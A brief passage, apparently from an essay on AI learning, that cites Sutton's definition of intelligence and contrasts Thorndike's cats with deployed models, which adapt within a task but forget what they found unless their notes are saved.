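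Sutton's argument about learning is stronger. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting behaviour. Thorndike's cats got faster from one trial to the next, but most released models adapt only within a task. An agent that spends an hour discovering why a program fails can use what it has found for the rest of that task, but its network stays the same, so unless something saves its notes, it will have to discover the same thing again the next day.
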